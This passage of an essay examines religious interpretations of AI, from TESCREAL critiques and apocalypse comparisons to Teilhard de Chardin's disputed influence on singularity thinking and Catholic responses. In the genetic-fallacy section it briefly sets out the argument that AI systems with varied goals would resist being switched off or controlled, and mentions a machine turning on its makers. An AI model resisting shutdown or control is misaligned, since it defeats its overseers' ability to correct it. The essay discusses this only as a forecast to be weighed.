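Critics have objected that the acronym TESCREAL covers too much. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist Ozy Brennan wrote in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Treating them as one religion therefore groups together people who disagree about whether the end of the world is coming. Brennan did concede some likeness between the camps, comparing their hostility to that between different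 kinds of Lutherans.

O'Gieblyn and Torres both trace transhumanism through Huxley, but O'Gieblyn connects him to Teilhard, while Torres connects him to eugenics and leaves Teilhard out. Huxley had both connections, and each critic chose the one that suited their argument.

Torres has better evidence that these ideas influenced AI companies than that they have Christian origins. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company, and backers associated with effective altruism helped to fund its rival Anthropic. These connections don't show that the ideas came from the Book of Revelation. Torres grew up evangelical, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left transhumanism as well. Together with O'Gieblyn's story, this suggests that transhumanism appeals to people who have lost their faith, though it can't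 explain why it appeals to people who never had one.

### Guidepost or gotcha

Participants in the dispute over AI now commonly call their opponents religious. In April 2026, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky had condemned the attack.

The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns objects to this use of the idea in *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay for the online forum The Immanent Frame. She thinks that when Torres calls AI development a secular religion, he is accusing people of "counterfeit secularity", or claiming to be guided by science while secretly being driven by a faith. She says scholars of religion soon learn that trying to rescue people from delusion usually makes it harder to understand them. For her, the term "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a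 sign that people are making claims about a better future that deserve a closer look.

She has a similar objection to the argument from eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenics was ordinary science, and statistics developed alongside it. So much of modern science has some connection to eugenics that one can infer little about any one project from a connection alone.

Van Geuns demonstrates her approach on Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics". In 1904 he wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", meaning that science should take over religion's work of guiding people in politics and marriage. She finds a similar handover in Altman, who calls society "a form of advanced intelligence" and thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. Companies train their models on what those generations wrote and then sell access to the models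 by subscription. Something that belonged to everyone passes to a few firms, and in Altman's story this sounds like the next step in history.

Van Geuns's method is useful because a critic intent only on proving that Altman is religious would probably miss this. She is a little unfair to Torres, though. Torres's main complaint is that these beliefs endanger people, and a critic can think that and still study them carefully.

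Her advice is also hard to put into practice. In *Digital intervention*, the introduction to the same group of essays, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen ask what the singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". They also say that talk of such a God distracts people from the growing power of corporations. That may well be right, but their rhetorical question is much closer to a gotcha than to a guidepost. Neither van Geuns's argument nor theirs involves Teilhard.

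### Six stages and a better myth

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (February 2026) makes the most detailed comparison between AI doom and the biblical end of the world. Thelot finds six stages in most stories of this kind. The world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of what is coming, and suffering follows. Humanity's survival is then in doubt until a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version, the suffering is mass unemployment, the threat is a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and the saviour is the researcher who works out how to give it the right ones.

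Thelot has to combine two groups to complete the pattern. In the AI version, the prophecy that technology will free people from their mortal bodies comes from optimists like Kurzweil, while the threat of extinction comes from the doomers. Yudkowsky's story stops at the fourth stage, with everyone dead. Thelot also says that the catastrophe is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise, but doomers warn about it because they think people can still prevent it.

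Thelot adds the judgment that Geraci's pattern left out, by asking who could afford an uploaded mind or a place on another planet. Facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown people more often, and Thelot expects the builders of later systems to favour the same people as today. The question of who could afford these things is a good political one, but it doesn't depend on any link to the Book of Revelation. Thelot doesn't mention Teilhard.

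Geraci returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Futureproofing Humanity*. The publisher's description presents existential risk as a story in which only enormous investment in technology can save people from extinction, and in which they then become immortal and travel to the stars. Geraci thinks the modern world needs a myth, so he doesn't want to get rid of such stories. He asks for a "responsible" one that serves a shared human civilization. He can hardly mean a false belief by "myth", since he wants a better one and the book's list of dangers includes real ones such as asteroids and nuclear war.

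On the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, Geraci discussed the book together with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the Mesopotamian poem about a king's failed search for immortality. The choice suits his aim of getting people to care more about civilization than about living forever. The poem also shows that the wish to escape death is much older than Christianity. Teilhard doesn't appear in the book's description.

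### Does a religious ancestry count against a forecast?

Unlike Geraci, Thelot considers the accuracy of the predictions. Thelot concludes from the resemblance between AI warnings and older prophecies that the warnings matter less for policy and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

This is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments, and the dream isn't evidence for or against it. Similarly, Thelot's six stages can't show whether the warnings about AI are true, which is what a government needs to know when deciding what to do about AI.

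Critics can also use the argument from religious origins against one another. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Torres and Gebru's claims about millenarianism to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, when Löwith was writing. If religious origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would discredit the critics' ideas as much as the ideas they criticize.

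The origin of a belief matters when the believer's confidence is the only evidence for it. If engineers expect the singularity only because they grew up around people who expected the Second Coming, their confidence shouldn't persuade anyone, just as a stopped clock is no evidence of the time. But this doesn't make the forecast false or weaken any other arguments for it.

Thelot makes a better argument by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of the next prediction. However, the list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to add it. Many of the people on it also relied on scripture, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer an argument that people can examine. They say that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if somebody switches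 the machine off, so machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to resist control. Critics can look for a mistake in this reasoning, but its resemblance to Revelation won't help them find one.

Researchers can also check claims about AI progress directly. An intelligence explosion requires AI to become good at AI research, and Anthropic has tested this with its model Claude. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. This is some evidence that AI is taking over the kind of work forecast, regardless of whether Kurzweil took his ideas from Teilhard.

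The figures don't show that progress will continue at this rate or that a more capable machine would turn on its makers. Baggot would deny that an uploaded copy was the same person even if all of Kurzweil's dates turned out to be right, so no measurement of AI progress could answer his objection.

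## Whether Teilhard belongs in the lineage

Critics who mention Teilhard disagree about how much he matters. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, an admirer, makes the most ambitious case for Teilhard's importance in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008). He thinks Teilhard was "almost surely the first" to describe technological progress speeding up until human intelligence becomes superintelligence. He adds that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, and then Moravec and Kurzweil, took up Teilhard's work.

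Steinhart had a practical reason to look for a common ancestor. He thought conservative Christians in the United States had enough power to shut transhumanism down, and he hoped reading Teilhard would help transhumanists find allies among liberal Christians.

### Was Teilhard first?

Teilhard noticed that technology was accelerating. Steinhart reads him as holding that information technology was growing in a "geometrical progression" and that machines were starting to multiply their own growth. Teilhard also wrote that thought might one day "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself".

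But Steinhart finds a singularity in Teilhard only by combining passages about different events. The acceleration occurs as the noosphere grows. The break comes later, and Steinhart acknowledges that Teilhard identified it with the *parousia*, the return of Christ at the end of the world. The mind that becomes superintelligent is also humanity's collective mind, whereas Good and Vinge were writing about machines that surpass people. If acceleration toward a break is enough for a place in the lineage, the historian Henry Adams has an earlier claim than Teilhard, since he argued in 1909 that thought was speeding up toward a limit it might reach by 1921.

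Steinhart is open about how much he updates Teilhard. He considers Teilhard's belief in conscious atoms obsolete, so he replaces "consciousness" with "computation" throughout. He also sorts Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs, although he later counts only four kinds of self-organization in Teilhard, beginning with the stars. These changes make Teilhard easier for transhumanists to use, but they also make him look more like Kurzweil, whether or not Kurzweil ever read Teilhard.

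### What later writers took

Tipler is the clearest case of borrowing. He and Barrow discussed Teilhard in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), and Tipler called his own theory the Omega Point. In that theory, life spreads through the universe until the universe stops expanding and collapses. The collapse releases more and more energy for computation, so at the last moment the universe becomes an infinitely powerful computer that can bring back everyone who ever lived by simulating them. Tipler described the Omega Point as "a self-programming universal Turing machine", meaning a computer that can run any program and rewrite its own.

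So Tipler is one candidate for the person who took Christ out of Teilhard's picture. Steinhart thinks Teilhard would have rejected Tipler's theory, because Teilhard believed that any material machine would reach its limits. Steinhart also accepts that the theory was apparently refuted when astronomers later found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

Moravec's link to Teilhard is second-hand. Steinhart says Moravec took ideas from Barrow and Tipler, and cites Moravec and Tipler together on reviving the dead by simulation. But Teilhard didn't expect anyone to be revived in a computer, so if Moravec got this idea from Tipler, he got something Tipler had added to Teilhard.

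The evidence for Kurzweil is weaker still. Steinhart lists him in the abstract among those who took up Teilhard's work, but the article shows only that Kurzweil has a "somewhat weaker" theory of the same type, in which evolution moves toward God without arriving. Steinhart says many transhumanists use Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. That is possible, but showing it requires tracing how the framework reached them, and the only route Steinhart traces goes through Tipler.

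An idea can resemble Teilhard's without coming from him. The astronomer Fred Hoyle believed that a superintelligence controls the cosmos, and the physicist Paul Davies guessed that he might have got this idea from Teilhard. VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* traces it instead to Olaf Stapledon, the British novelist who wrote *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937). Stapledon imagined telepathic species merging into a single cosmic mind, and he drew on Hegel rather than Teilhard.

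Stapledon may also have a better claim than Teilhard to a place in the history of the singularity. The VoegelinView essayist, citing the historian George Dyson, claims that Stapledon's fiction gave I. J. Good the idea of networking computers. Good later described the intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted him in the 1993 essay on the singularity. Vinge also quoted Ulam's recollection of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress. This lineage can be traced without Teilhard. But the essayist goes too far in calling Stapledon "the formative father of the internet", since engineers had many other reasons to connect computers.

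### Huxley, *Wired* and *Cybergrace*

Teilhard and Julian Huxley were friends. They met in Paris in 1946, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man* (1959), where he recalled that they had been following parallel roads since their twenties. He admired Teilhard's account of evolution but couldn't go along with his attempt to reconcile it with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

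Huxley also left Christ out, and said so. He had his own evolutionary religion long before he met Teilhard, so their ideas are better described as parallel than as inherited. Their friendship may have encouraged both men in what they already believed.

Huxley may have taken the word "transhumanism" from his friend Teilhard, but he changed what it meant. Teilhard wrote in 1950 of humanity's "accession to some sort of Trans-Human", a year before the lecture in which, according to O'Gieblyn, Huxley used "Transhumanism". Teilhard's Trans-Human lies beyond the critical point, after what he called "dematerialization", while Huxley was thinking of people on Earth developing new possibilities. Ilia Delio (2020) points out in *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe* that Nick Bostrom later took the word from Huxley. The word has a Christian ancestry with or without Teilhard. Delio also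 notes that Dante had invented a similar verb, *trasumanar*, for what happens to human beings in God's presence.

Teilhard's revival in the 1990s owed a lot to Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg, whose article "A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain" (*Wired*, June 1995) presented him as a prophet of the internet. As Jennifer Cobb, she then wrote *Cybergrace* (1998), a book about finding God in the digital world. Moravec had published *Mind Children* and Vinge his essay before the article appeared, so neither can have got the idea from this revival. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near* came later, so he could have read her, but that doesn't show that he did.

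Writers on networks borrowed from Teilhard much more openly. Marshall McLuhan used the word "noosphere" and credited Teilhard when he described electronic media as a technological brain for the world. The VoegelinView essayist says that John Perry Barlow, who popularized the idea of the internet as an "electronic frontier", was also indebted to Teilhard. This influence is well documented, but it concerns connections between people, and a person can believe in a global mind made of human beings without expecting a machine to become more intelligent than all of them. The essayist also sees Teilhard's influence in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the internet "the planet's nervous system", but Dennett could have used that metaphor without drawing on Teilhard.

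### Bringing the end into history

Even if Teilhard was only a minor source for the idea of the singularity, he could have made the mistake that critics find in it. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin (1901–1985) accused modern movements of "immanentizing the eschaton", or turning the Christian end of history, which lies beyond the world, into something people could bring about within it. He thought this was an illusion that led to brutal politics. Unlike Löwith's account of people who gave up God, Voegelin's objection applies to believers too.

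The VoegelinView essayist accuses Teilhard of believing that humanity will reach the Omega Point by extending its nervous system through electronic networks. The essayist also caricatures him as predicting a humanity of "egoless, immortal electrical Christ-energy".

Teilhard's own words make a stronger case. He wrote that the spark of the parousia, Christ's return, can be kindled only between heaven and a humanity that has "biologically reached a certain critical evolutionary point". In the Gospels, nobody knows when Christ will return and believers have to be ready at any time, but for Teilhard the return must wait until humanity matures with the help of schools, laboratories and computers.

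He was also sure that humanity would get there. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he considered whether microbes, war, sterility or revolution might end the human story early, but decided he had "higher reasons for being sure that they will not happen". Steinhart classes this with what Barrow and Tipler called the Final Anthropic Principle, the claim that intelligence must appear in the universe and will then never die out. Steinhart finds every version difficult to defend. Tipler argued for it on the grounds that it is beautiful and that physicists trust beautiful ideas.

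Voegelin's political worry has some basis in Teilhard as well. Teilhard called for a "nobly human form of eugenics". In *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching*, Graham Jenkins (2025) cites the scholar John Slattery on such passages. He also points to one in which Teilhard places Australian Aborigines behind white Westerners in evolution. If history has a known direction, it is easy to rank people by how far along they seem. Jenkins thinks that these passages leave Teilhard's main vision intact, but that nobody should apply that vision to society without a separate ethical test.

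### What his defenders reply

Teilhard had an answer to the charge that he dissolved God into the world. He wrote that the centre on which everything converges must be "pre-existing and transcendent". Even in the passage about the parousia, heaven must also act, so a mature humanity is a condition of Christ's return but doesn't cause it. Tipler's Omega, by contrast, exists only if life builds it. Teilhard's answer doesn't fully meet Voegelin's criticism, because Teilhard still puts the condition inside history and is certain that people will fulfil it.

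He also denied that people would lose themselves in Omega. He held that "union differentiates", meaning that people joined by love become more distinctly themselves. At the end, he said, God would be "all in everyone", and nobody would turn into God. Steinhart tries to show that this makes sense with an example from the philosopher Josiah Royce. A perfect map of England, drawn on the ground in England, would have to include a picture of itself, and that picture would include another, without end. England could hold many such maps, each drawn from a different place and each showing all the others. Steinhart suggests that every person at Omega could likewise contain a perfect image of every other person and remain separate. This model keeps people distinct, but it also lets everyone see everything in everyone else, which would hardly reassure Davis, who worried that networks were destroying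 privacy.

Delio defends Teilhard mainly by separating him from transhumanism. She says he wanted transformation, while transhumanists want enhancement. He distinguished "well being", which material progress can provide, from "more being", which comes from deeper consciousness and closer union with others. On this view, a man who lives to 300 with a perfect memory has more well being, but he has more being only if he also loves people better.

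In an earlier passage that the P2P Foundation quotes, Delio answered Steinhart directly, arguing that Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life rather than escape it through technology. The texts don't support such a clear distinction. Teilhard looked forward to controlling heredity and influencing the development of the brain, and he imagined scientists producing a new wave of organisms. Delio is right that he valued these things for the sake of a greater union, but he still expected people to improve themselves by artificial means.

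Delio's argument about suffering separates Teilhard from the transhumanists more successfully. Bostrom has named Nietzsche as an inspiration, yet Nietzsche thought people need suffering in order to create, and transhumanists want to get rid of it. Delio puts Teilhard closer to Nietzsche. For Teilhard, suffering belongs to a universe that God hasn't finished making, and love can turn it into something new. But she admits that Teilhard never developed a theology of the crucified Christ, and she fills the gap with the theologian Jürgen Moltmann and the psychologist Carl Jung. Teilhard himself once called the problem of evil "merely an optical illusion of the mind".

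The claim that Teilhard kept the body is only partly true. Delio stresses that the noosphere grows out of biological life and doesn't replace it. Teilhard called the kingdom of God "a prodigious biological operation" and insisted that the saved would be physically part of Christ, but he also expected humanity to dematerialize at the critical point. Steinhart reconciles these views by supposing that each person's body is a kind of program, which would go on running at a level of physics deeper than matter. The saved would then still have bodies, but this idea of the body comes from computer science and brings Teilhard closer to the people Delio wants to separate him from.

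### A direction without a test

Jenkins begins by accepting much of what transhumanists say about human nature. He treats humanity as a process and follows Aquinas in locating the image of God in human reason. On this view, our ancestors of half a million years ago were less human than we are, and our descendants may be more human and bear God's image more fully. Teilhard's cosmology lets Jenkins see technology as part of this growth toward God.

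Jenkins then judges transhumanism by five principles of Catholic social teaching: natural law, human dignity, human flourishing, the common good and care for creation. This teaching began with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), a letter about industrial labour. Under this teaching, treatments that restore health are generally acceptable, but changes that go beyond restoring health call for caution. Jenkins fears that if only the rich can enhance themselves, they will come to look down on everyone else.

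The two halves of Jenkins's argument are in tension. He insists that all living human beings bear God's image equally, whatever their abilities. But if greater reason means a fuller image, an enhanced person would seem to have more of it, which would give the hierarchy he fears a theological justification. He leaves open whether redesigning human reason would perfect human nature or lead it astray. Teilhard's cosmology can't settle that question, because it describes where evolution is going but not which inventions would help it get there.

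Seth Villegas's Boston University dissertation, *The desire to upload* (2023), uses Teilhard and Moltmann to compare Christian theology with transhumanism. He concludes that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history and directs what people do. Christians who think God works through nature have more in common with transhumanists than their labels suggest. In a survey he cites, 62 percent of transhumanists were atheist or agnostic, but 24 percent called themselves religious or spiritual.

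Villegas also contrasts Teilhard with Max More, the philosopher behind Extropianism. More believes in perpetual progress and rejects any final goal, so his arguments count against any Omega Point. Villegas replies that digital immortality is a final goal for transhumanists whether or not More admits it. That may be true of people who mainly want to avoid death, though living forever doesn't commit anyone to a particular destination.

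### Remaining human or becoming human

The dispute over how God acts became more public in 2026. On 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Church about artificial intelligence (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

Leo takes up transhumanism in the third chapter. At the launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) summed up his warning by saying that neither AI nor its transhumanisms will save us. Such ideologies treat total autonomy, machine consciousness and the overcoming of human limits as forms of salvation. Leo thinks that they create new kinds of dependency and inequality, and that people learn compassion and generosity partly through their limits. Rowlands placed this in a long line of papal teaching that markets, nation-states and "historical forces" cannot save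 anyone, all of which Voegelin could have agreed with.

Delio answered Leo in the National Catholic Reporter on 8 June. She praised his concern for workers and his defence of human finitude, but objected to his statement that our duty is "to remain profoundly human". She thinks "remain" treats the human being as already complete, so that the Church only has to guard it, and she argues that Teilhard's verb is "become". She quotes nothing Leo wrote about Teilhard, but introduces Teilhard herself as the theologian who could have given Leo a better answer.

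Her essay in the National Catholic Reporter also reverses the role that critics usually give Teilhard, presenting him as an alternative to transhumanism. She writes that transhumanists use technology to escape the individual body, while his "ultrahumanism" uses it to deepen the life people share. She suggests that people look for love and counsel in chatbots because the Church taught them to look for God only outside themselves.

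Two Irish Catholic responses expressed unease. The Association of Catholic Priests' *Does ‘Humanness’ Evolve’?* called it startling that anyone would mix such faint praise with such radical criticism. In OLA Ireland's *A Reflection on Magnifica Humanitas and the deeper question*, a writer who has long used AI and teaches others to use it called Delio's essay serious but compared it to a conversation at high altitude, in language most of the world doesn't recognize.

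Delio is also a little unfair to Leo. On Rowlands's account, Leo thinks limits help the heart to expand and the soul to grow in wisdom, so he does expect people to change. He and Delio differ more over what should change them. Her position also creates a difficulty for Teilhard's defenders, whose best reply to Voegelin is that Omega is transcendent and doesn't depend on the world for its existence. Delio faults Leo for making God too transcendent, and in her 2020 article she writes that "God is completed by humankind in directed evolution." If Teilhard meant this, Voegelin's charge is much harder to answer.

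In *The God Test* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright draws on Teilhard to argue for slowing AI development. Teilhard is an awkward source for this argument because he praised computers for speeding up thought and was certain that humanity wouldn't destroy itself, which leaves little reason to slow down. But he also knew that the forces drawing people together could produce totalitarianism, and he thought only love could prevent it. Love between strangers grows slowly, and companies can build a network, or a superintelligence, long before it develops. A Teilhardian can therefore argue for delay, but only by giving up Teilhard's certainty that humanity will reach Omega.
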